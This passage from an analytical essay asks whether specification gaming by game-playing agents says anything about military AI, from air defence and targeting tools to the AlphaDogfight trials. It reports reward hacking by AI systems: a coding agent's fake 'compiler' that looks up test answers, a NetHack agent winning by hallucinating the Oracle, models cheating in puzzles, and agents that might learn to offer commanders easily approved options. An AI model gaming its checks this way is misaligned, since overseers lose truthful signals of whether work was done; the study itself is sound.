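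In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether the food had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. Khosrowi argues that comparing mechanisms then helps much less, at least for researchers who rely on statistical data, and suggests that they may also need qualitative evidence. Deciding whether to field a new weapon requires predictive extrapolation, so interviews with the engineers who built the simulator may be more useful than another set of scores.

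Reiss would rather not start from the model at all, because extrapolation adds the uncertainty of the inference from model to target to the uncertainty of the original study. Suppose a direct study of the target would be right with probability 0.7, and the inference is right with probability 0.85. Studying the model instead is then worthwhile only if that study is right with a probability of more than about 0.82, since 0.85 × 0.82 is roughly 0.7. With the boat, what happened is hardly in doubt, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the inference. An armed force that can test its own system has little reason to extrapolate from a model, but outside analysts often can't see the system and have fewer alternatives.

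Reiss recommends starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would establish it. A model can still suggest the hypothesis. LaFollette and Shanks similarly distinguished animal models that suggest ideas about human disease from those that researchers use to test causal claims about it. The boat is useful in the first role because it might prompt a tester to ask whether an air-defence program can collect points for interceptions while leaving the city it is supposed to protect undefended.

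A shared mechanism can justify more than a hunch if somebody has checked that the target contains it. Howick and colleagues give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers. Doctors who put those facts together would have had good reason to test the drug in the elderly before prescribing it to them, though they could not have worked out how many would die. Similarly, an official who learns that a fire-control program was trained in a simulator to maximise a score has good reason to test it for specification gaming before fielding it, but cannot work out how much harm it might do.

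## The argument that gaming is a general tendency of optimisation

An official who tests a fire-control program for gaming because a boat once circled a lagoon is relying on a general argument about optimisation. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can write down everything that matters in a rich task, so designers train the system on a proxy.
2. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the designers would approve of the method.
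3. More optimisation pressure, such as longer training, a larger model or better search, finds more of the exploits that the proxy leaves open.

If all three premises are true of a system, its designers should expect gaming. The argument is attractive because it can apply to a missile battery even if the battery doesn't resemble a boat race. However, each premise can be true in a form too weak to support the conclusion. For instance, training might reinforce any exploit the system finds, but the system might almost never find one.

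### How well experts write reward functions

Few people dispute that rich tasks need proxies, but how often designers get them wrong is less obvious. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this on 30 people who should be good at designing them. The participants came from four American research universities and had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. All but one were students, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a game called Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus payment for the best results.

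The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would not have kept itself fed as well as it could. The functions worked in 83 percent of cases when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

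One participant simply ranked the four states from best to worst, giving 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. But the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that sets out for it has only about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty again, and it loses a point for every step it then spends both hungry and thirsty.

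Most participants (83 percent) ranked the states like this, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. They could have avoided the problem by giving only a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, which every available algorithm could learn from, but 97 percent added other rewards.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function could work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Agents trained on one such function averaged a total of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A contractor who keeps a proven reward function but changes the training method might therefore introduce a new failure. This matters because practitioners usually design reward functions by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest one that way.

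An hour on a toy problem is very different from a weapons programme with years of review. Training also doesn't always find the policy that scores highest on the reward function. The study shows that specialists make these mistakes easily, but not how many would survive review.

### When a proxy leaves room for gaming

The premise that training favours score by any route is close to a plain description of training, since the procedure adjusts the agent using only the reward. The harder question is whether a typical proxy leaves a bad route open. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for the total it can expect under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

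J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose a cleaning robot has only three policies. Its owner cares about how many of ten rooms it cleans each day, but the proxy awards 10 points for a completely clean house and nothing otherwise. (The house is invented, but the pattern of values comes from an example by Skalse and colleagues.)

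| Policy | Rooms cleaned (true reward) | Points (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean every room | 10 | 10 |
| B: clean four rooms | 4 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

No switch among these three policies raises the proxy score while lowering the number of clean rooms, so the proxy is unhackable. If the robot instead chooses at random each morning, with a one-in-ten chance of following A and otherwise following C, it cleans one room and earns one point a day on average. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but cuts the number of clean rooms from four to one, so the same proxy is now hackable.

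The main theorem generalises this. It applies whenever the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. When neither exception holds, some small change to the policy raises its value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because those also contain an open set.

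The theorem does not cover finite lists of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. A fire-control system that could choose only from a dozen fixed firing plans would be one such case. Its designers would still have to find the proxy, since the proof shows only that one exists.

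A more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't consider where training is likely to lead, or how much harm a bad switch would do. Thorough training on the proxy in the table would lead the robot to policy A, which is what its owner wants, so this proxy is hackable but probably harmless. A proxy can also count as hackable because it fails to reward some wonderful behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, an outcome nobody needs to worry about missing. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that engineers had usually managed to avoid hacking in practice.

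*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a robot that started with policy B and ended up with A would have improved. This definition seems closer to a defence ministry's concern, which is whether training on the proxy left it with a worse system than it had before.

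### Goodhart's law

Economists call the wider problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control, and the law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

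The mildest form of Goodhart's law, called regressional, occurs whenever a measure equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high score on the measure then also selects for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally, a candidate who measures 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will be worse than its height suggests, but probably better than one chosen at random. Every inexact measure has this effect, which makes the results of optimisation worse than the measure suggests but not harmful.

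In the extremal form, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limits. The circling boat seems to be an example, since points and progress rise together in ordinary play, but the agent found a part of the course where they don't.

The causal form involves changing the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler example, in which a language model's longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers run longer. If so, training for length makes the answers longer but no more informative.

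The adversarial form needs another party with its own aims. According to a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. This form matters in war because an enemy who learned that an air-defence program was scored on interceptions could send it cheap drones to intercept.

Optimising a proxy therefore does not always end badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, which statisticians call a long tail, pushing the measure too far can damage the goal. The paper distinguishes this from a weaker effect, in which further optimisation is merely useless. Designers know least about the tail because it consists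 of rare cases, and nobody seems to have measured it for a military simulator.

### Whether more optimisation finds more exploits

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on how gaming changes with capability. They used four simulators: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They deliberately wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulators. Some gave the wrong weight to one of several aims, some measured a related but different quantity, and one measured the right sort of quantity in only part of the area.

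They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large, depending on the simulator. As further checks, they trained some agents for longer and gave others finer control over their actions or more accurate observations. When the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

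The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a proxy, the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to leave the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, but the average journey took much longer because some passengers never arrived. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

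In most of the simulators, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated when gaming occurred, so checking for that correlation would have falsely reassured a designer.

Pan and colleagues built the flaws into the proxies, so the figure of five in nine does not estimate how often real proxies fail. Two of the five failures are also debatable, though the three traffic failures are more convincing. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the researchers counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. In the COVID simulator, the larger network kept both infections and restrictions low by imposing restrictions early, which the researchers considered politically damaging.

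These older results came from small networks that learned each task from scratch, and later experiments on language models often found the opposite trend. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a simple file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a second set of tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test results, though even the strongest had one. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

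This gap is a loose measure of gaming, because ordinary bugs can also make a program fail hidden tests. In one blatant case of gaming, though, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the test inputs it had seen. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that larger models hack less, though even the largest still does some hacking under the best reward.

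*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) suggests how to reconcile the old results with the new ones. Language models played three puzzle games with planted loopholes, and most cheated more often as the puzzles became harder, for example when they had fewer guesses at a hidden word. Greater capability makes a system better at finding exploits, but also better at doing the task properly. In the motorway task, merging could never earn as much reward as stopping, so greater capability could only lead towards the exploit. In the programming tasks, a correct program passed every visible test, so a model that could write one had nothing to gain by cheating.

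Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that fits this explanation. The agent could make an item appear without using any materials by selecting it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted the item as crafted, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents that started from a general model of human play relied on this trick and failed to learn even the steps towards a simple pickaxe. Agents that started from a model of the first few minutes of human play learned to craft properly. After that, the trick was less rewarding than proper crafting, because real tools led to ores and much larger rewards.

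### The agent that hallucinated its goal

The best illustration of stronger search finding a new exploit comes from the dungeon game NetHack. In one task, an agent is rewarded for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. *Motif* (2023) used a language model to judge which of the game's messages looked like signs of progress, turned the model's preferences into an extra reward, and trained an agent on both that reward and the task's own.

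Dharna and colleagues put the agent's success rate at 40 percent, though the original paper gives about 30 percent. Either figure looked like a breakthrough until the researchers watched the agent play and saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, which it killed and ate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed near another monster, without attacking it even if it attacked first, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check tested only the monster's appearance, so it recorded a win.

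Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not discovered this exploit. An agent trained on the task's reward alone didn't find it either. The trick requires patience, skill in combat and a long sequence of unlikely steps, and the extra reward seems to have given the agent the abilities it needed. This supports the premise that better search finds more exploits. It also means that gaming may appear in a simulator that has shown none for years when somebody introduces a better learning method.

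However, the earlier algorithms had missed the intended solution as well as the exploit, so their failure to find the exploit did not show that the reward function was sound. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The game, the loophole and the learning algorithm had not changed. Stronger search made the exploit reachable, but wording that nobody had thought important determined which of the two solutions the agent learned.

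### Proxies that worked, and hacking that was hard to produce

The same NetHack experiments included a separate task, which was to get a high game score. Agents trained only on the language model's assessment of progress scored higher than agents trained directly on the score. They killed more monsters and lived longer, whereas the agents trained on the score rushed down into levels they weren't ready for. An indirect measure can therefore be a better training signal than the quantity it stands for.

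Pan and colleagues had a similar success with one of their Riverraid proxies, which rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points, which was the true aim. But a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

EleutherAI had difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to hack coding problems, even though the problem descriptions hinted at the loopholes. This is also evidence against a strong general tendency to game specifications. In one example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. The researchers were limited to fairly small models and short runs, so longer training might have changed the result.

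Their follow-up tests separate the ability to find exploits from the tendency to use them, which the general argument conflates. GPT-OSS 20B cheated far more often than Qwen 3 32B when nobody asked it to, but when the prompt told them to look for exploits, each found about 35 percent of the new kinds. Since the two models were about equally able to cheat, the difference must come from tendencies left by their earlier training. The premise about optimisation pressure, as people usually state it, concerns only ability.

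### How general the tendency is

Almost any proxy that differs from the true aim leaves room for gaming, because it will rank some pair of policies wrongly. Even in tiny games, specialists often write proxies that rank important ones wrongly. Gaming itself is much less general. It depends on whether an exploit earns more reward than honest behaviour the system could actually learn, whether training ever tries the exploit, and how long training continues afterwards. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, stopping training early enough prevented the problem in every case tested, but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concludes that language models can clearly game their objectives, but leaves open whether they would do so under natural conditions.

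These conditions are not specific to games. They could all hold for an air-defence program that engineers train for months in a simulator, on a task too hard for it to do well, with points for something easier. They are less likely to hold if the program can do the real task and earns the most points by doing it. A more capable model could make the conditions more or less likely to hold, so developers can't assume that an upgrade will stop gaming, or that it won't introduce gaming in a program that showed none before.

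## Whether fielded security systems are optimised in the way game agents are

The argument about optimisation does not apply to a system that was not optimised the way game agents are, so a sceptic can accept the argument and still dismiss the boat as evidence about defence. An older air-defence battery follows rules that engineers wrote, and a program that finds vehicles in satellite images learned from labelled pictures. Neither spent millions of attempts learning what earns points, so neither had the chance to discover an unintended way to score, as the boat did in the lagoon.

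Published work supports this objection fairly well. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort military AI by type of system and argue that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that field uses are rare outside games, robotics and language-model training, and those it covers are in areas such as pricing and building control. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) gives a practical reason in cyber defence, which is that many learning algorithms need millions of interactions and each interaction on a working network has a cost. Even the EFF white paper that cited the boat, Eckersley's *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), was making a forecast when it described reinforcement learning as something armed forces would "be tempted to deploy".

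However, the survey deliberately excludes robotics and language models, which are probably the two forms in which a defence ministry is most likely to buy reinforcement learning. The objection has to be checked separately for each kind of system.

### Where optimisation enters

In supervised learning, developers collect examples, each with an input x (say, a photograph) and a label y (say, "tank"). Training adjusts the model f to reduce its total error on the N examples:

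error(f(x₁), y₁) + error(f(x₂), y₂) + … + error(f(x_N), y_N)

An image classifier's answer about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so it can't make its examples easier. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help determine which situations it encounters, and so which rewards are available. The boat, for example, could steer into the lagoon and stay there.

Two things therefore matter for gaming: whether anything pushes the system towards a higher score, and whether the system's output can change what it is scored on next. The table sorts military systems by these two criteria. Developers seldom publish their training objectives, so most of the proxies in the table are inferences.

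| Where optimisation enters | Examples and public status, 2025–26 | Likely proxy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: engineers write the rules | Patriot air defence (fielded) | None | Ruled out, unless the software searches for high-scoring plans |
| Supervised training | Maven image recognition (fielded); Cheongeom anti-tank missile (in production) | Agreement with human labels | Marginal |
| Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Centaur and Saab's own fighter-pilot software (flight trials) | Simulated combat results | Possible |
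| Reinforcement learning of a language model, before sale | Claude in the Maven Smart System (used in 2026); Agent Network (announced June 2026) | Human ratings and automatic checks | Possible |
| Further changes in service | Army Cyber Command's agents (in use under human review) | Reviewers' approval | Possible, and could begin after testing |

### Rules written by hand

Patriot is the US Army's primary air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it (CSIS, *Patriot*). In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes. John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the company had adapted the rules for that mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s.

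Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's engagement rules too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Their rules suited one task but had ended up governing another, which resembles a badly specified objective. But no training process had searched those rules for a loophole, so a learned exploit was not among the causes.

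The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) describes the rule-based software in nuclear command and early-warning systems as predictable and transparent. CEPA, another think tank, says much the same of air defences, cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before diving at a target). It says these are predictable partly because armed forces typically restrict them to particular targets and uncluttered surroundings.

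Weapons described by the same name can belong to different classes. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, uses simple tracking functions to find radars. Russia's Lancet is also a loitering munition, but it reportedly uses AI to choose targets (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*).

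Hand-written software usually can't game its objective, but software that searches for the highest-scoring plan can be an exception. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, US forces in the 1990s used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to help optimise the transport of people and supplies. Suppose the designers of a similar planner told it to minimise the average delivery time of everything that arrives. Without learning anything, it might find that it could improve its score by never sending the slowest shipments, since the average leaves out anything that doesn't arrive. This example is invented, but it closely resembles the traffic agent that left a car on the slip road. The objection is therefore too narrow if it considers only systems that learn by trial and error.

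### Supervised recognition

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's main effort to bring AI into military work. Its image-recognition side now belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects and identifies objects in pictures and video, and sets human accuracy as the standard to meet or exceed. The agency has also sought contractors to label training images, in a deal worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA seeks help training AI to translate imagery for targeting intel*. Spending that much on labels suggests that the training is largely supervised.

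Maven's detections feed into other platforms. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. The system also contains language models, so it belongs to more than one class.

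The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom missile trained an algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames so that the missile could lock on to a fixed target without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. A possible shortage of training data is a good reason to worry about the missile's accuracy, but it is unrelated to specification gaming.

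Israel's Lavender is harder to classify because its training method is not public, and most of what is known about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues describe it as a database that gives people a risk score based on, among other things, their phone use, social-media contacts and changes of address, then flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. The score is clearly a proxy, since moving house often is not the same as being a combatant. But a system can use a very poor proxy without gaming it. Gaming would require some process that rewarded Lavender for, say, getting its recommendations approved, and there is no public evidence of one.

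### Whether learned shortcuts count as gaming

Someone who thinks the boat is relevant can reply that supervised systems take shortcuts too. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training examples. If every tank in a set of training photographs stood in a forest and every lorry stood in a desert, a model could label all of them correctly by checking for trees. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

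The tree detector is closer to goal misgeneralisation, like the agent that ran past the coin, than to gaming. It resembles gaming in that it meets its literal objective, matching the labels, in a way that nobody intended. But it would mislabel a tank in the desert, and so do badly on the same measure that it was trained on.

Faulty labels are closer to specification gaming. If analysts regularly overlook camouflaged missile launchers when they label images, a model that also overlooks them will score well in any landscape, as long as those analysts supply the labels. The measure itself is wrong, as it was with the boat. But the model has only copied the analysts' mistake, not found a way round the task, so it seems clearer to call this a bad proxy than a gamed one.

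Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe another borderline problem. Developers might train a system on many landscapes but repeatedly adjust it against field tests in temperate Europe. Its results there would improve while its performance in the tropics declined, even though its training had covered the tropics. In this case the developers are optimising for a proxy, the European test results. The model has not learned an exploit, but anyone who relied on those tests would be misled much as if it had.

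CycleGAN, the image program that hid details of a photograph inside a map, found a clear exploit even though it did not learn by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. The name of the training method is therefore not decisive. CycleGAN could exploit its task because the map it produced was also the input from which it had to reconstruct the photograph.

Recognition systems could develop a loop like that. NGA says it wants analysts to give its models more feedback. If the detections that analysts confirm became labels for the next round of training, the model's output would affect its own training examples. Easily confirmed targets might then crowd out important ones, as in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical decision-support system. NGA has not said that its feedback works this way, and it could avoid the problem by also having analysts label images in which the model found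 nothing. For supervised systems trained in the ways armed forces are known to train them, learned shortcuts are a more serious risk than gaming, which is marginal.

### Control learned in simulators

Learned control systems are the military systems most similar to the boat, and the public examples are still in trials. The German company Helsing trained its Centaur software by reinforcement learning, mainly by having it fight copies of itself. Helsing's systems have flown more than 500,000 simulated hours, according to Army Recognition. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur had controlled a Gripen E fighter and signalled to the pilot when to fire, in flights that began in May 2025. Saab has since flown its own agent. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* says that Saab's agents refine their decisions "against defined objectives" but does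 not list the objectives.

Centaur will also fly Helsing's planned uncrewed jet, the CA-1, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*, reports that the first flight is planned for early 2027 and that the first version is due to enter service in 2029. If that schedule holds, the objection will soon no longer apply to combat aircraft.

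### Language models and Agent Network

Language models have arrived much faster. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with leading American AI companies (CDAO, 2025). War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* reports that the department's generative AI service, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million users within six months. Most presumably use it for office work, but US Central Command also used Claude to generate and prioritise targets in Iran.

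These models first learn to predict text, and their developers then train them with reinforcement learning, using rewards that may come from people's ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats training on human feedback as a use of reinforcement learning during training, not as evidence of a comparable system that controls something in operation. This distinction is fair because companies mostly reward these models for tasks such as writing code, not for choosing targets.

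That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. An exploit that works on one coding test is useless to a model that ranks targets. But a tendency to satisfy the check instead of doing the task might carry over, and EleutherAI found that models differ in this tendency. An armed force that buys such a model gets one shaped by rewards that the force did not design and probably cannot inspect.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is the clearest sign of where this is heading. An agent here is a model plus software that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan over many steps. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the announcement from the Department of War (as the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders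 with options within seconds. CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and the named contractors are Palantir and a newer company called Lumbra.

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its intended scope is still wide, running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in CDAO's description (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Work will start with decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. CDAO also refers to "development and experimentation", so it is too early to count Agent Network as a fielded system.

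The announcement does not name a model or training method, or use the words "language model". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) treats the agents as based on language models. This is very likely right, since the announcement mentions the country's leading AI companies and the agents mostly read and summarise.

How closely Agent Network will resemble the boat depends on what its developers do with those models. If they use the models without further training, the agents will have only the habits left by earlier training. If they train them further on, for example, how often commanders accept an option, the agents will be learning a command task from a proxy reward that officers supply. They might learn to offer options that look decisive and are easy to approve. Requiring the commander's approval would still prevent an agent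 from striking on its own, but it would not prevent gaming, because the training would have rewarded the agent for getting that approval.

This shift extends beyond Agent Network, which was announced in a press release. Staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the Iran war, with a working version of each due within 24 hours. About half are still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which notes that the figures come from a single interview. A defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that the department lets people build their own agents, and admitted that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

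### Systems that keep changing

A system that keeps learning after it is fielded can also acquire an exploit then. Since April 2026, US Army Cyber Command has been building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an agent workforce. The agents do analytic work for cyber operations, and for now a person reviews all of it. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that staff check the work daily, retrain the agents where necessary and give them more autonomy as they prove reliable.

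Whether this creates pressure to game depends on what "retraining" means. If staff only rewrite an agent's instructions after a mistake, the pressure is weak. If they repeatedly update the model to produce work that reviewers accept, approval becomes a reward. Even without new training, keeping only the agents that pass review would favour whatever gets past reviewers, as selection does in digital evolution. But selection among a handful of agents would be far weaker than optimisation over the millions of trials behind a typical exploit in a game.

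Memory is a separate source of change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information from earlier work changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. They add that its objectives may shift under operational pressure. Such a shift need not be gaming, since it may not involve a reward, but it means that an early finding that a system does not game its objective becomes less reliable over time.

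### How much of today's inventory the objection covers

Nobody can say what percentage of fielded security systems are optimised the way game agents are, because the necessary information isn't public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 AI-enabled military systems, 15 of them already deployed by 2024, but don't say how developers trained them. Wood and colleagues had to fill gaps in the record with educated guesses. They found little public information about how TITAN, a truck-mounted station that uses AI to help find targets, works, so an outsider can't tell whether the objection applies to it. The US Army has nevertheless moved TITAN into production and expects eight more over 18 months, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.

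The objection applies to nearly all fielded weapons whose workings are public. They follow written rules or recognise targets from labelled examples, so the boat example is poor evidence about them. But if we count users or decisions influenced instead of weapons, language models may already make up the larger share of military AI, and their developers train them partly with reinforcement learning.

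Reinforcement learning reached targeting through general-purpose models that AI companies had trained mostly for civilian work. In 2018, the obvious worry was that armed forces would put a game-playing agent in charge of a weapon, but that is still some years away, at least in public programmes.

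## Air-combat and cyber-defence simulators as intermediate cases

Armed forces have sponsored game-playing agents for military tasks in simulators since at least 2019. These simulators are closer to fielded systems than a boat-racing game is, because defence organisations choose the task and experienced pilots or network defenders can judge the result. They are still games in the sense that somebody had to write down what counts as winning.

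### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from 2019 to 2020 to find out whether AI agents could learn dogfighting, close-range combat between fighter aircraft. The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme meant to build pilots' trust in automated aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, which ran fights between two F-16s much faster than real time. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account.

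APL trained its best opponents by self-play. The newest agent fought older copies of itself, most often the more skilled ones. Once the agent was winning often enough, the software added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and continued training.

The simulator gave its true score only at the end of a fight, which gave an untrained agent little to learn from. Shaping rewards can give feedback earlier, but DeMay and colleagues warn that these tend to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". The team preferred to start its agents on easier tasks and gradually move them towards the real one.

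Eight teams competed, and Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won. Its agent, Falco, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final and then beat an F-16 weapons instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. Falco flew straight at its opponent and hit it as the two aircraft closed. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation.

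Falco also had perfect information, which no real pilot has. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position and motion, with no sensor noise. To score a hit, an aircraft had to keep its nose within about one degree of the target, a margin of about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet. Even a modest error in the opponent's reported position could have caused Falco to miss shots it made reliably.

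### What the simulator charged for

Lockheed's team published the rules in detail. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain, there was no trigger to pull. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it was pointing at it from a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was:

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

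Damage was 0.4 at a range of 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, and dropped to zero at closer range. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it went below the hard deck, an altitude limit of 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The published rules contain no penalty for a near miss or a collision. In training, American pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from too far ahead of the target. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the final, that the simulator left these limits out and that both aircraft, including Banger's, "were violating routinely".

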